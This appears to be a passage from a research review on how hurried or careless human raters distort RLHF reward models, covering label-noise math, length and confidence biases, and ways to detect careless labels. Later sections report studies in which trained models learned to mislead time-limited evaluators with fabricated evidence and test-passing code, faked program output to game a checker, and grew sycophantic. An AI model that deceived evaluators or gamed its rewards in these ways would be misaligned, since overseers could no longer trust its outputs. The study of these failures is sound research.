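The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies randomly assigned people to a time limit, or to a comparison they had to complete before continuing. Arena voters, ChatGPT users and paid raters see different questions, have different skills and want different things, so comparing them can't show how much of any difference in their votes comes from being in a hurry.

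In a simple test of time pressure, researchers could give paid raters the same pairs of answers, with three minutes for some raters and ten for others. In some pairs, one answer would contain a planted error that a careful reader could find. If the hurried group missed more of these errors, time pressure would be the likely cause. To study gating, a chatbot company could randomly vary whether users can skip the comparison. Planting serious errors in answers people rely on would be wrong, so the company could instead ask independent experts to judge a sample of the pairs later, as Arena's researchers did.

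The experiment would also need to show whether hurried raters made random mistakes or tended to favor, for example, the longer answer. To distinguish these, the researchers would have to put the planted errors in the longer answer half the time and vary which answer appeared first.

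## Does low effort blur the reward signal or bend it?

Until someone runs that experiment, nobody can say how many hurried raters click at random and how many share a shortcut. But we can use the Bradley-Terry model to work out how each would affect a reward model. Random clicks spread evenly over all pairs shrink the gaps between scores. A shared shortcut can put answers in the wrong order, and so can random clicks that fall mostly on certain pairs.

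### Random clicks

Suppose careful raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the better of two answers is ahead by a true gap of Δ points. A share e of the raters click at random. The chance that a vote goes to the better answer is

P = (1 − e)σ(Δ) + e/2

The first part is the careful raters' votes for the better answer, and the second is half of the random clicks. With Δ = 1 and e = 0.3, careful raters choose the better answer 73% of the time, but P is 66%. A reward model fitted as if every vote were careful estimates the gap as the log odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), which gives 0.67 instead of 1.

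The better answer still wins unless everyone clicks at random, but its lead over an even split shrinks to (1 − e) times what it would have been, where e is the share of raters who click at random. A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 70% as large takes 1/0.7², or about two, times as many labels. If half the raters click at random, it takes four times as many, and if 90% do, it takes 100 times as many.

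Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found the same factor for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assumed noise flips a share ε of the labels. Flipping 15% has the same effect as 30% of raters clicking at random, because half of the random clicks match what a careful rater would have chosen. Their upper bound on the trained model's error grows as 1/(1 − 2ε), so offsetting the noise takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. This guarantee applies to a corrected version of the training that uses the flip rate as an input.

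Random clicks shrink large gaps the most. If 30% of raters click at random, a true gap of 3 looks like 1.49, and no gap can look larger than 1.73, because the worse answer always gets at least 15% of the votes. A reward model would therefore underestimate how much worse a disastrous answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers in a way that amounts to training with the formula for P and e = 0.1. This recovers the original gap if the assumed share of random clicks is right.

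Random clicks can also leave the ranking of many answers unchanged. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied votes affected by factors the reward model isn't given, such as who is voting or a lapse in judgment. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Random clicks pull every average toward 50% by the same proportion, so the order stays the same.

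Experiments also show that accuracy declines gradually as the share of random labels grows. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores 50%, when a quarter of their training labels were random. They scored 76% with half the labels random, 72% with three quarters and 53% with all of them. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell more than the average, from 68% with a quarter of the labels random to 55% with three quarters.

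Random clicks can do more damage when there are fewer labels, as in a simulation by Zhao and colleagues where such clicks moved two chatbots five places. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) also found that ordinary Bradley-Terry rankings got worse when the researchers added spammers to two datasets, but some of those spammers were malicious, so randomness wasn't the only cause.

### A shared shortcut

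Now suppose the same share of raters always picks the longer answer, and the better answer is shorter. Only careful raters vote for it, so

P = (1 − e)σ(Δ)

With Δ = 1 and e = 0.3, P is 51%, so the better answer barely wins and its apparent gap falls from 1 to 0.05. Once e passes 1 − 0.5/σ(Δ), most labels favor the worse answer, and collecting more of them only reinforces the error.

| True gap | Careful raters choosing the better answer | Apparent gap, 30% click at random | Apparent gap, 30% pick the longer answer | Share of shortcut users that reverses the majority |
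|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.35 | −0.26 | 20% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.67 | 0.05 | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.19 | 0.47 | 43% |

The closer two answers are, the fewer careless raters it takes to bend the reward signal. At a true gap of 0.2, it is enough for about 9% of raters to be careless. Close pairs are probably common, since developers often compare two answers from the same model.

The shortcut helps the better answer when it is also the longer one, raising its share of the votes to 81% for a true gap of 1. If the better answer is longer in half of the pairs, it gets an average of 66% of the votes, the same as with random clicking. A developer who only checked how often the votes agreed with expert judgment would see no difference between the two groups of raters.

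The reward models would be very different, even though the labels contain the same number of errors. After random clicking, a better answer scores 0.67 points higher and length has no effect. After the shortcut, a better answer scores about 0.75 points higher and a longer one about 0.7 points higher, so length counts nearly as much as quality.

### The same error rate, different outcomes

Experiments with automatic checkers show how much the pattern of errors can matter. Developers also train language models on problems such as arithmetic, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. Because no human raters are involved, researchers can choose exactly which mistakes the program makes.

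*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes random mistakes of this kind. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, its mistakes slow training but don't change the final result. If it accepts both equally often, the model learns nothing useful, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, the model gets worse. When a checker judges at random a share e of the time and correctly otherwise, its two acceptance rates differ by 1 − e, the same factor by which random clicks shrink a lead.

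Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random mistakes by a checker with systematic ones. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models went from about 20% correct to 90%. Random mistakes delayed this improvement but hardly changed the final accuracy.

The researchers then had the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", training stalled at a lower level. When it was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the model learned to write something that looked like a Python program and make up its output. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage because answers that began with it mostly contained sound arithmetic, unlike the Python-style answers.

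The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse. A checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed training, and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

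Picking the longer answer resembles the harmful mistakes in the experiments because it rewards length, which a model can easily increase. But the experiments probably exaggerate the danger from hurried raters. The checker accepted its chosen word every time, while only some raters take the shortcut and the others still reward quality.

### When attention depends on the question

So far, the careless share has been the same for every pair. In practice, raters may read two short answers and skip two long ones, or notice a spelling mistake and miss a false claim. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with one equation:

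log odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is the gap a rater would find after considering everything relevant. Attention is how strongly that gap affects the choice, and when attention is zero, the gap has no effect. The default is any pull that doesn't depend on the gap, such as a habit of choosing the left-hand answer. The equation draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop gathering information when more of it isn't worth the effort.

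In this model, a pair can be hard because the answers are close or because the difference is hidden. Suppose two answers differ by 0.4 points and attention is 1. The log odds are 0.4, so 60% of raters choose the better answer. Now suppose one answer contains a subtle but serious error, so the true difference is 4, but attention is only 0.1. The log odds and the vote are the same as before. A Bradley-Terry reward model records the same small gap for both pairs, although choosing wrongly matters far more in the second.

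If raters pay equal attention to every pair, their level of attention only stretches or shrinks the scores. If attention varies, the reward model can rank answers in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing shows this with three answers. A is long and excellent (worth 2 points), B is short and decent (1), and C is short and poor (0). There are no defaults. Raters easily see that B beats C, but few read enough of A to appreciate it.

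| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer | Gap in the fitted scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 1.11 |

In any set of scores, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The direct votes between A and C imply a lead of 0.4. Adding the leads from the other two votes gives 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. No set of scores can match all three votes. The closest fit gives A 0.98 points, B 1.11 and C 0, so the reward model ranks B first.

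The result from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains why Bradley-Terry training scores B above A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B loses narrowly to A but beats C easily, so it averages 64%. B's score is higher because its advantage over C was easy to see. The outcome also depends on which pairs the developer collects, because comparing A and B more often would give more weight to A's direct win.

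Random clicks could produce the same votes. Suppose the answers are really worth 4, 2 and 0 points, and everyone reads both answers when comparing B with C, but 74% of raters click at random when comparing A with B and 80% when comparing A with C. The percentages in the table and the fitted scores stay the same. So random clicking reliably preserves the ranking only when it is spread evenly across comparisons, which it isn't when raters skip whatever looks long or difficult.

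Attention can also vary between people. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. This difference between participants may reflect eyesight as much as effort, and comparing bars is much simpler than comparing chatbot answers.

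### What choices alone can't reveal

It would be useful to estimate attention from the votes and correct for it. Xing proves that this is generally impossible without further information. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the log odds are 0.4, and all of these explanations fit equally well:

| Default | Attention | True difference | What happened |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | A is slightly better, and raters noticed |
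| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | A is far better, but the difference is hard to see |
| 0.4 | 0 | anything | Raters ignored quality and favored A out of habit |
| 1.4 | 1 | −1 | A is worse, but habit outweighed its faults |

Collecting more votes only confirms the 60%. A larger reward model doesn't help either, because the missing information isn't in the data. A developer can rule out some explanations, for instance by shuffling which answer appears on the left. If all defaults are zero and raters pay at least some attention, the majority shows which answer is better, though not by how much. Xing suggests collecting other evidence, such as how long each choice took.

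A rater's default is particularly hard to notice when it depends on a feature of the answer itself. If raters like a familiar format, the reward model can add a few points to every answer that uses it. The scores are then perfectly consistent with one another and predict the votes well, but they measure format as well as quality. A good fit to the votes therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has learned to measure quality alone.

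Even when the developer knows how attentive raters were, low attention increases the number of labels needed. Xing calculates the minimum number needed to tell which of two answers is better. It depends on the square of attention times the true difference, so halving attention quadruples it. For a true difference of 1 point and at most a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least about 13 labels at attention 0.5, 52 at 0.25 and 324 at 0.1, and no number is enough at zero attention.

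Low effort complicates a common way of saving money on labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label gives the most information about the gap between two answers' scores when the answers are nearly tied, so it makes sense to collect more votes on pairs that split raters evenly. But if raters split because nobody read the answers, more votes like theirs are useless. It would help more to ask fewer people and give them the time or tools to find the difference.

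### A test on real votes

Votes don't directly show how much attention voters paid, but uneven attention should leave inconsistencies like the one among A, B and C. Xing looked for them in the public Chatbot Arena votes that Zhao and colleagues had used. Xing removed ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained contained 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

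Xing split the log odds into a part that scores could represent and a cyclic part that they couldn't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Some of this would appear by chance even if scores described voters perfectly, so Xing simulated such voters 2,000 times. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The evidence for some inconsistency is fairly good, but its strength depends on how votes are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both sides, the p-value rose to 0.06. The effect is also small. After allowing for chance, using scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit carried by a fair coin flip.

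Xing cautions that the result doesn't establish inattention as the cause. The votes combine different people and different questions, which can create cycles even if everyone reads carefully. One chatbot might beat a second mainly on coding questions, while the second beats a third mainly on poems. Arena also chose which chatbots to compare.

The breakdown of votes by topic is inconclusive. The excess was largest on coding questions, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, which fits the idea that code takes effort to judge. But with so few votes this could be chance (p = 0.088), and there was no excess on math questions, which can also be hard to check.

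The test would also miss some of the worst errors. If every careless voter prefers longer answers, and each chatbot has a typical length, most of that preference can show up in the chatbots' scores instead of creating cycles. A low cyclic share would therefore not show that voters were careful.

### How training amplifies a lean

Training a language model on a reward model's scores can turn a modest bias in the labels into a large change in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows exactly when this happens. It starts from the standard objective of raising the average score without moving too far from the original model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1, where k measures how hard training pushes toward high scores.

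Suppose the reward model gives longer answers an extra 0.7 points, and the original model writes a long answer 20% of the time. If long and short answers are otherwise equally good, light training with k = 1 raises the share of long answers to 33%. With the same labels and k = 5, the share rises to 89%.

Training makes a behavior more common if the behavior has a positive covariance with exp(k × score) across the original model's answers to a question. When k is small, this means that answers with the behavior score higher on average than answers without it, but when k is large, a few extremely high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose correct answers all score 0, while 10% of flattering answers score 3 and the other 90% score −1. Flattery scores lower on average, so training with k = 0.1 makes it rarer, but training with k = 1 makes it more common because the few flattering answers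 that score 3 become much more likely. If the original model never flatters anyone, this training can't make flattery more common at any k.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the scores back to the raters. They consider pairs of answers to questions in which the user holds a false belief, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' votes, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the raters' log odds of preferring the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

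Light training can reduce agreement even when most votes favor it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. Agreement gets 54% of the votes overall, yet its average log odds are −0.09 because the one lopsided pair outweighs the nine mild ones. Careful raters therefore have some power to offset a common mild bias, provided that some mistakes are obvious enough for nearly everyone to reject.

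Random clicking weakens that protection. If 30% of raters click at random, the vote in the tenth pair can't fall below 15%, while the nine mild pairs move only from 60% to 57%. The average log odds become +0.09, so light training would now increase agreement. Random clicks can't reverse the majority in any single pair, but even when spread evenly across pairs, they can reverse the effect of training by hiding how strongly careful people object to a few answers.

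The theory assumes unlimited labels and ideal training, but a test supported its main prediction. Using public reward models, Shapira and colleagues found that for about 30% to 40% of questions containing a false belief, answers that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than those that didn't. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

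Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that labels from people who judge answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do, produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. A rater may favor agreement because it seems kind or because they share the user's mistake, and the second reason should be strongest when the rater is the user. Low effort would plausibly strengthen the effect, since a user who doesn't check a correction has little reason to abandon their own belief.

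### Could working conditions bend the labels?

Raters' circumstances can also bias the reward signal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may come to favor immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, especially on questions about grief, loneliness or crisis. Nobody has yet shown that this happens in preference labeling.

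Their arithmetic shows why a small shift could matter. If, hypothetically, raters give 20% of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer, that answer's share of the overall vote rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split evenly then splits 53% to 47%, which gives the sympathetic answer a reward advantage of 0.12. Training multiplies that answer's odds by about 1.13 when k = 1 and by about 3.3 when k = 10.

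Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also distinguish directional error from correlation between raters, which are easy to confuse. The 3-point shift is a directional error, so averaging doesn't remove it, even if raters work independently. Correlation makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between raters in the same group is 0.1, their votes are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. Adding groups with different working conditions would reduce this uncertainty, but the 3-point shift would remain if strain is just as common in the new groups.

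The evidence that this work causes lasting strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people spend their days looking at violent or abusive material. Some moderators may also compare chatbot answers, and that work may include distressing questions, but public reports don't show how often either happens. Distress is also different from haste, so a rater could be upset and still read every word.

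The hypothesis predicts that a rater's preference for validating answers will grow with exposure to disturbing material. Testing this would require individual rating histories, which companies generally keep private. It also predicts that models trained on affected labels will become more validating on questions about distress, but not on neutral ones. Researchers can look for that pattern in public models, but finding it wouldn't prove the cause, because a company may have deliberately trained its model to respond warmly to people in distress.

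## Do trained reward models carry the marks of careless labeling?

A rater who only glances at two answers can see which one is longer, has bullet points, sounds more confident or agrees with the user, but finding out which one is accurate takes work. If many labels come from raters who only glance, a reward model trained on them should reward length, formatting, confidence and agreement too much, and accuracy too little.

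Researchers have found all of these biases in reward models. But careful raters may also like bullet points, and a reward model can pick up a bias that no rater had, so showing that careless labeling caused the biases is much harder than finding them.

### Length and confidence in early studies

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets whose labels came from very different sources, then measured how closely each model's scores followed answer length.

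| Dataset | Source of the labels | How often the preferred answer was the longer one | Correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WebGPT | Human labelers | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | Upvotes from the site's users | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | None; a program asked a model for a better and a worse answer | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The human labelers only slightly preferred longer answers, yet their labels produced the reward model whose scores tracked length most closely. When the researchers trained a language model on those scores, its average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When they compared only answers of similar length, just 2% of the gain in reward remained.

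The researchers also tried a reward that measured only answer length. On WebGPT questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model. The judges may also have favored length, so this doesn't show that the longer answers were better.

Carelessness can't explain the RLCD result, because no person chose between those answers. Singhal and colleagues trace much of the length bias to the way reward models learn. Their reward models' predictions stayed near chance confidence on most training examples, and the few examples they learned to predict with high confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer was labeled better. Length is easy for a reward model to pick up, just as it is for a hurried rater.

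The evidence on confidence involves raters more directly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
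|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When answers sounded more confident, the researchers found more errors in them, but the crowdworkers reported fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong, but that doesn't explain why crowdworkers missed so much more in the confident ones. In a related experiment, a separate group gave each answer an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered that score most, while factual errors had much less effect.

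When one of two answers belonged to a different question, these crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. But noticing that an answer is about the wrong subject takes only a glance. Their pay is better evidence of how much checking they did. They received £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both answers and look for seven kinds of error, and the instructions told them to look facts up online.

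This looks like weak satisficing, where people do every step but less carefully. But the study didn't vary the pay or the time, so it can't show whether slower raters would have resisted the confident tone.

### Biases in newer reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to create pairs that differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair.

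The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. People chose flattering answers about 50% of the time. The reward models chose them no more often than people did, while general chatbots acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time.

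Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them among the best available. For math problems, they compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer of about 171 words, then with a padded right answer of about 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance on the first comparison but usually scored the right answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to score the wrong answer higher when the right one was padded.

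The developers of those newer models had selected their training data to remove the preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected. So a current reward model's length bias may reflect its developers' corrections more than its raters' habits.

Reward models still score answers higher for sounding confident. When Fein and colleagues began a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the five reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged.

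To test for agreement with users, the researchers used only questions that each reward model got right on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored agreeing with it 24% to 63% of the time. These questions have known answers, so the results show that the biases reduce accuracy and don't just reflect taste.

### Did the reward models copy their raters?

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how strongly each of the five features correlated with being chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the model clearly favored features that people, overall, mildly disliked. This suggests that the model didn't simply copy people's preferences. Noise in people's judgments could pull their correlation toward zero, but it wouldn't normally change the sign.

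The people in this study may have been unusually careful. For most of the features, each person judged at most three pairs and had to explain every choice in writing. The raters behind the training data may have been in more of a hurry, and the reward models could have learned from their hurried choices.

An analysis of 2,500 training examples compared the training labels with careful judgments, one feature at a time. Length, vagueness and flattery had about the same association with the training labels as with the careful judgments, so hurried raters don't explain why the reward models favored long or vague answers. The careful judges' preference for lists was stronger than the preference in the training labels, which suggests that people really do like lists.

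Jargon fits the hurried-rater explanation best. When only one of two answers in the training data used it, that answer won 54.4% of the time, and the careful judges chose jargon less often than that. Technical words are a superficial sign of expertise, so they might impress someone who is skimming. But the difference could also arise because the rewritten pairs made the jargon more obvious. The training collection also combines several datasets, and not all of its labels came from people, so even this is weak evidence about tired or hurried raters.

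### Other possible sources

Some biases may come from the answers that raters saw. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formatting in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing answers. Voters may have liked the lists, but better chatbots may also use more of them. In that case, voters who judged only the content would produce the same pattern, and the reward model would still learn to associate lists with winning.

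Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the formatting from answers without changing the words. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, favored the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76%. An AI judge isn't rushing to reach a website or meet a deadline, so a judge can have a strong format bias without being in a hurry. GPT-4 Turbo could still have inherited the bias indirectly, since OpenAI trains its models partly on human judgments.

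A reward model's biases may also come from the pretrained language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, and trained on the same 80,000 preferences. When scoring one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the two differed in how highly they scored words about personal power and achievement compared with words about relationships. More preference data narrowed the gap, but a large one remained between another pair of reward models trained on over 630,000 preferences. That pair was designed to preserve more of the original language model, which may have helped the bias persist.

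*RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, whatever preference data they learned from. Fein and colleagues tested three reward models that shared a training pipeline but started from different language models, and found that they agreed with a user's wrong answer 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Similar training can therefore leave different amounts of bias. The smallest model did this most often, so size may matter as well as pretraining.

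*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), which examines whether models favor one group of people over another, provides evidence on the other side. The language models' preferences differed before reward training and became more alike after it, which suggests that most of the final bias came from that training. All three studies can be right, because preferences for certain values, for a familiar writing style and for a group of people may have different sources. None of the three measured whether pretraining causes a preference for length or lists.

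### Planting errors in the labels

Researchers can avoid some of these uncertainties by adding errors to a dataset themselves and seeing what changes. Real datasets already contain many doubtful labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, are noisy. Not all of this noise comes from carelessness, since careful people also disagree.

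In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added errors to between 5% and 50% of labels and trained small language models directly on the results. They took the correct labels from a large reward model. Below 30% errors, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the trained model's win rate against the original model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% errors but made it slightly worse at 50%, where the labels were completely random.

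Gao and colleagues compared label flips spread evenly over all pairs with two kinds of error that fell mostly on close pairs. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm. None of them simulated raters taking the same shortcut. The researchers considered simulating raters who judge only the last part of a text, as earlier robotics research had done, but decided this was unrealistic. Someone skimming a long answer might do something similar, so the experiment left out the kind of error that matters most here.

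Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF with some of the preference labels swapped at random. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved in a smaller model when 16% of labels were swapped, and in a larger one at 33%. Those rates are equivalent to about a third and two thirds of raters clicking at random. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the smaller gap.

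Wu also found that a reward model can favor longer answers more strongly after random errors are added to its training labels. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 with no labels swapped and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which left the labels with no information about quality. Although random labels should in theory teach a reward model nothing about length, a model trained on limited data can learn accidental patterns, and length is one of the easiest to find. Such patterns could equally favor short answers, so the pretrained model may also have contributed. The exact increase is uncertain because the two figures use different measures of correlation and come from a handful of training runs.

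If this result holds up, a reward model's preference for length doesn't prove that its raters chose longer answers to save effort. The raters may have clicked at random, and the model may have learned to favor length on its own.

Far fewer errors can have a large effect if they follow a pattern. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with lists or bold text from a dataset, then added pairs in which the formatted answer always won. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on answers that were identical apart from formatting.

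| Planted error | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Random swaps (Wu) | 10% | Accuracy fell by 0.9 points |
| List always wins (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.14% | Preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5% |
| List always wins (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7% | Preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5% |
| Bold text always wins (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.7% | Preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88% |

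The smallest dose was only about 100 planted pairs. The tests in the table measure different things, so they don't show that one patterned error has the effect of hundreds of random ones. The planted pairs were also unusually effective at teaching the error, because the answers in each pair differed only in formatting, the formatted answer won every time, and the researchers had removed the ordinary examples that could have taught the reward model otherwise.

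A consistent bias in ratings doesn't always harm the reward model, however. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in how raters used a rating scale. Reward models trained with the shift scored between 81% and 85% on RewardBench, compared with 84% without it. Such a shift affects good and bad answers alike, unlike a preference for lists.

### Errors on close pairs

Hurried raters probably make most of their mistakes on close or difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models this by letting the chance of a labeling mistake depend on the two answers being compared. It lists distraction as one cause of mistakes.

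Wu swapped the labels of either the clearest 30% of pairs or the closest 30%. Swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clearest left it largely intact. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues, who found that errors on close pairs did no more harm than other errors. The results probably differ because Wu reversed every close pair, which consistently rewards the slightly worse answer. Gao and colleagues' simulated raters became less reliable on close pairs but still chose the better answer at least half the time. Careless clicking should look more like these simulated ratings, unless raters share a shortcut that regularly picks the worse answer.

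Wu also ran an experiment with 50 people that shows raters can be weakly committed to their choices. Participants chose between two chatbot answers and then had to explain why. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to object in 91% of those cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

Raters who missed the switch may have barely read the answers, or the two may have seemed about equally good to them. The page no longer showed both answers side by side, so raters had to rely on memory to notice the switch. The explanations from those who missed it were as long as usual and took as long to write. A developer therefore can't assume that a rater who writes a full explanation made a careful choice.

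### Evaluators with a time limit

Even raters who are trying hard can miss errors if they don't have enough time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers and ten students to judge the output of language models before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and the students had ten minutes to judge a computer program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

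| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On the reading task, the trained model made up evidence or picked it selectively, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests.

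The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they weren't slacking off. But a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. They had to skim or search for the relevant part, however hard they tried.

The experiment had no group with more time, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the time limit caused. It also doesn't show that hurried labels produced the misleading models, because the first reward model in the table was trained on labels from people who had no time limit, and the programming reward didn't come from human labels.

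Other researchers later examined the code and found a more basic problem with the reading task. The training program had cut each passage to its first 482 tokens. According to an AI model they used to check, 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one because it didn't see the passage. That left little to learn except how to sound convincing.

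They reran the version with the reward model trained on Arena votes, this time giving both models the full passage, using a newer language model, and asking it to reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50%, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but not all of the original result.

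The rerun covered only one of the three setups and used no human evaluators. On the programming task, the critics found that the training program had also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test how much that mattered.

The original team replied that it had weakened the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. It also said that training software commonly cuts text short, and that nothing in the training had explicitly rewarded deception. The critics pointed out that the paper hadn't mentioned the shortened passages or the missing text.

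If we accept the reply, the reading experiment simulates extreme carelessness, in which the judge scores an argument without reading the passage it is about. Such a judge would plausibly teach a model to be persuasive instead of accurate. But real raters usually read something. The rerun also gave the full passage to both the judge and the language model, so it can't show how much a better-informed judge would help by itself.

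None of these studies directly tested the effect of low effort by training one reward model on labels from hurried raters and another on labels from unhurried ones, so they don't show how much of any bias comes from low effort. Low effort is a plausible cause of the reward for confident errors, since checking facts takes time and the crowdworkers evidently spent little. The case is much weaker for length, because reward models also learned to favor it from labels that no rater had given.

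## How can a pipeline tell that a label was given carelessly?

A developer who wants to remove careless labels before training needs evidence beyond the label itself. This evidence can come from questions with known answers, repeated questions, other people's answers, or the time each answer took.

### Control items

A control item has an answer that the developer already knows. reCAPTCHA put one in every puzzle, and an employer of paid raters can mix a few into each batch. For example, a control item might pair a sensible answer with one that belongs to a different question. Someone who clicks at random fails half of these pairs on average and has about a 3% chance of passing five in a row.

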